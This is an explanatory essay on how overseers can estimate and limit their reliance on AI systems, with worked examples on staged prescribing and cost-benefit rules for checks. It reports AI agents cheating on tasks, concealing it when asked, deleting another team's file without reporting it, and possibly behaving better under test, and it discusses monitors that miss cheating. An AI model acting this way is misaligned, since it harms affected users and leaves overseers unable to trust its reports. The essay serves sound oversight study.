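To learn more about the 70%, the overseer can test the system on questions that are increasingly hard to check. Staff might find that it is right on 98% of trial results, which take minutes to check; 90% of summaries of a disputed literature, which take an expert a day; and 75% of criticisms of a trial's design, which take a week. This decline would be a good reason to expect less than 98% accuracy on funding decisions. If accuracy stayed at 98% on all three kinds of question, the overseer could reasonably raise the 70%, though accuracy on funding decisions might still differ.

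### Ability and honesty

A system may also take a shortcut on a task it could do properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security startup Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It averages the results of 25 scenarios for each of 20 models.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. An overseer who measured only the free space would have given the agent full marks.

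| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this table mean little. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

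Ability isn't a reliable sign of honesty, even though several of the newest models are near the top. A score that counts completed tasks goes up when an agent cheats successfully, and only evidence about how the agent got its result can distinguish ability from cheating. A developer's name isn't a reliable guide either, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

Good behavior on one test may not extend to another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read, a test on which the ranking was very different. (Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.)

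Asking a system whether it cheated is a poor check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated without being prompted to, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Clear instructions do reduce cheating. In the tests Kouremetis describes, the strictest warning cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

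The AI Security Institute used another AI system to read the full record of each run and look for cheating. The institute treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. Suppose a monitor flags 8% of runs, all correctly, and catches 80% of the cheating in known examples. If cheating in the new runs is as easy to spot as in the known examples, the true rate is about 10%.

None of these figures measures how often the same agents cheat in everyday use. The rate could be lower if the test scenarios offer unusually easy shortcuts, or higher if agents behave better when they detect a test. When outputs can be checked, an overseer can address this by choosing at random which ones to check after the system has finished its work. The system can't take more care over the chosen outputs, so their error rate is a fair estimate for the rest. The charity can do this with drug trials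 but not with its funding recommendation.

### What people catch and what they miss

Another way to oversee a system is to combine its judgment with people's. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with more than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The questions came from existing tests with known answers, so the researchers could check answers even when the participants couldn't.

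| Test | People's majority answer | AI alone | Change in people's accuracy when the AI split up the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long texts (QuALITY) | 61.1% | 80.6% | +25 points |
| Facts to look up (FACTS Search) | 69.4% | 86.7% | +10 points |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 12.5% | 19.3% | +18 points |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% | −42 points |
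| Deception (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% | 0 |
| Deception (SHADE-Arena) | 42.2% | 57.8% | 0 |
| Deception (Web of Lies) | 73.3% | 81.7% | 0 |

The last column covers only questions on which the AI had low confidence, at most about 30 from each test, so its figures are rough.

On the 952 questions used for the main results, people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the AI's answer 68.9%. The majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so an overseer who always knew which to believe would have been right about 78% of the time. The best rule Xu and colleagues found for choosing between them, based on each side's confidence, was right 69.3% of the time. That is about four more correct answers than the AI alone, which could easily be luck.

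The rule had so little effect because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tests, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. This helped most when it saved work, for example by giving people one specific idea to check in a long text, or a nearly right answer that was easy to correct.

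Most of the gain came from accepting correct suggestions. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, on those it got wrong. People also tended to fix on the AI's first suggestion and dismiss the second, even when the second was right.

In the deception tests, people were better than the AI at recognizing attempts to manipulate someone and warning signs familiar from everyday fraud. The AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. On Hidden Agenda, people got 50 of 60 questions right and the AI got 49, but they tended to miss different things, so combining their answers well could beat both.

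Splitting each question into smaller ones didn't help with deception, because GPT-5-mini divided conversations by topic. For a conversation about gardening, people might get questions about gardening but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. An overseer who checks an output piece by piece could make the same mistake. The charity's staff, for example, could confirm every trial result in the funding recommendation without asking whether the system had left out trials that pointed against it.

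The participants were not experts, and experts might catch more. But current AI systems are much stronger than GPT-5-mini, so non-experts would probably add even less to them.

### The first 500 prescriptions

When experts can check an AI system's outputs, an overseer can grant trust in stages. Utah began doing this in October 2026 with a year-long pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system can prescribe topical acne treatments without a doctor's visit (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review.

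| Patients | What the physician does | Highest plausible error rate if there are no errors by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription first | 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

If the true error rate is p, the chance of n prescriptions in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 3% error rate, the chance that the first 100 contain no errors is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make this even less likely, so after 100 prescriptions without an error, 3% is roughly the highest plausible rate. In general, the limit after n error-free prescriptions is about 3/n, which gives 0.6% for 500.

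These limits assume that the physician notices every error, but automation bias can lead physicians to miss some. A physician who notices only half of the errors could find none in the first hundred even if the true error rate were 6%.

Clean runs also provide little evidence about rare disasters. If one prescription in 2,000 caused serious harm, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 500. Utah's main protection against this is the short list of treatments. A wrong acne cream may irritate the skin or do nothing, but it is unlikely to kill anyone. A state that wanted to let an AI system prescribe heart drugs would need far more than 500 patients.

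The weekly sample is likely to catch a sudden, large rise in errors quickly, but it can miss a low, steady error rate for weeks. Suppose the system writes 400 prescriptions a week and the physician checks 20. If an update raises the error rate to 10%, the physician has an 88% chance of finding an error in the first week. If the rate is a steady 1%, the chance is only 18% a week, and on average about 22 patients will have received a wrong prescription by the time the physician finds an error.

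After a major update, the physician should go back to approving prescriptions in advance for a while, because only the old version has a clean record.

### When is a check worth its cost?

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that studies of people and AI often ignore the effort that checking takes. Xu and colleagues' study, for example, used at least 2,856 human answers to gain about four correct ones. Ferrario and colleagues also note that a team's past success is evidence that its way of working is reliable, but doesn't show which answer is wrong today.

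An overseer can weigh the costs with four numbers. Let L be the loss from acting on a wrong output, C the cost of a check, D the cost of the delay it causes, and f the share of checks that find an error. If finding an error prevents the whole loss, checking every output first is worthwhile when

f × L > C + D

Suppose each check costs $10 of a physician's time and $2 in delay to the patient, and a wrong acne prescription costs $200 in discomfort and a second consultation. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 6% of checks find an error. An overseer who knows nothing about the system might fear an error rate of 20%, in which case each $12 check would save $40 on average.

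After n checks without an error, f is probably below 3/n. The overseer can therefore stop checking every output in advance after about

3L/(C + D)

clean checks in a row.

| Loss from a wrong output | Checking pays if f is above | Clean checks needed before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 6% | 50 |
| $2,000 | 0.6% | 500 |
| $20,000 | 0.06% | 5,000 |

If each check costs $12 and the first hundred prescriptions contain no errors, an overseer is justified in no longer approving them in advance only if a wrong prescription costs less than about $400. Stopping at that point seems reasonable for acne cream, but it would be much too soon for a drug that could put someone in hospital.

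Reviewing decisions afterwards, as in Utah's second stage, avoids delay. The review comes too late to prevent some of the harm a wrong decision does to a patient, but it can still protect later patients. Continuing to check a small random sample can also protect them by showing that the system has got worse, so it is worthwhile even when an individual check would not be justified on its own.

Checks may find no errors because the system makes none, or because the person checking can't recognize them. If nobody at the charity can tell a good funding recommendation from a bad one, f will be zero however bad the system is. The charity would then be right to follow the rule and stop paying for useless checks, but the rule wouldn't help it decide whether to follow the recommendation.

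### Acting on an answer that nobody can check

The overseer then has to compare the system with the alternative, usually their own judgment. Suppose the charity's staff would pick the best proposal 60% of the time. With a 70% chance that its record carries over, the system would pick the best proposal 87% of the time, so the charity should follow it. Even if that chance is only 30%, the system would pick the best proposal 71% of the time.

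This result assumes that the system does no worse than the staff when its record fails to carry over. If the system would be right only 40% of the time in that case, a 30% chance of the record carrying over gives it a 57% chance of being right overall, and the charity should keep its own judgment. So the overseer needs to consider both how likely the record is to carry over and how bad the system could be if it doesn't. For example, a system that favored proposals written in the style of published papers might do worse than the staff.

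Shared mistakes are a further reason for caution. Ten charities that rely on their own staff will probably make different mistakes and fund a range of projects, but if all ten use the same AI system, they may all neglect the same promising treatment.

The charity can also limit its potential loss by funding the recommended project in stages. It might give $1 million over two years and release the other $9 million if the project meets targets that outsiders can verify. It can then follow a system that it only half trusts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* similarly distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. The disadvantage is delay, which could be serious if full funding at the start would have led to a useful treatment two years earlier.

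### Refusing good advice and trusting too soon

Refusing to use a better system does harm, but the harm is easy to overlook because nobody can name the people the system would have helped. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Trusting a system too soon also does harm, as hospitals found with the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

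Suppose an office makes 1,000 similar decisions a year and its staff get 20% of them wrong. A new AI system would get 10% wrong if it is as good as it seems and 30% wrong if it isn't. Refusing a good system for a year would mean 100 avoidable mistakes, and adopting a bad one would mean 100 additional mistakes. If the two cases are equally likely, refusing the system is no safer than adopting it, because the expected number of mistakes is 200 either way.

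When the office can check the decisions, it can avoid most of either loss by testing the system on 50 past decisions that have known answers and that the system hasn't seen. A good system would make about 5 mistakes and a bad one about 15, which is usually enough to tell them apart. If the office has to use new decisions instead, testing 50 takes less than three weeks, and keeping the staff's decisions during that time leads to about five avoidable mistakes if the system is good.

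The charity has no such quick test for funding decisions. Better evidence could take 15 years to arrive, and by then the charity would probably be using a different system. If the charity's best estimate is that the system chooses better than its staff, refusing every recommendation until someone can prove it right would also be a serious mistake. But the less the charity can check, the stronger its reasons to keep the first grants small and to have staff rank the proposals before they see the system's choice.
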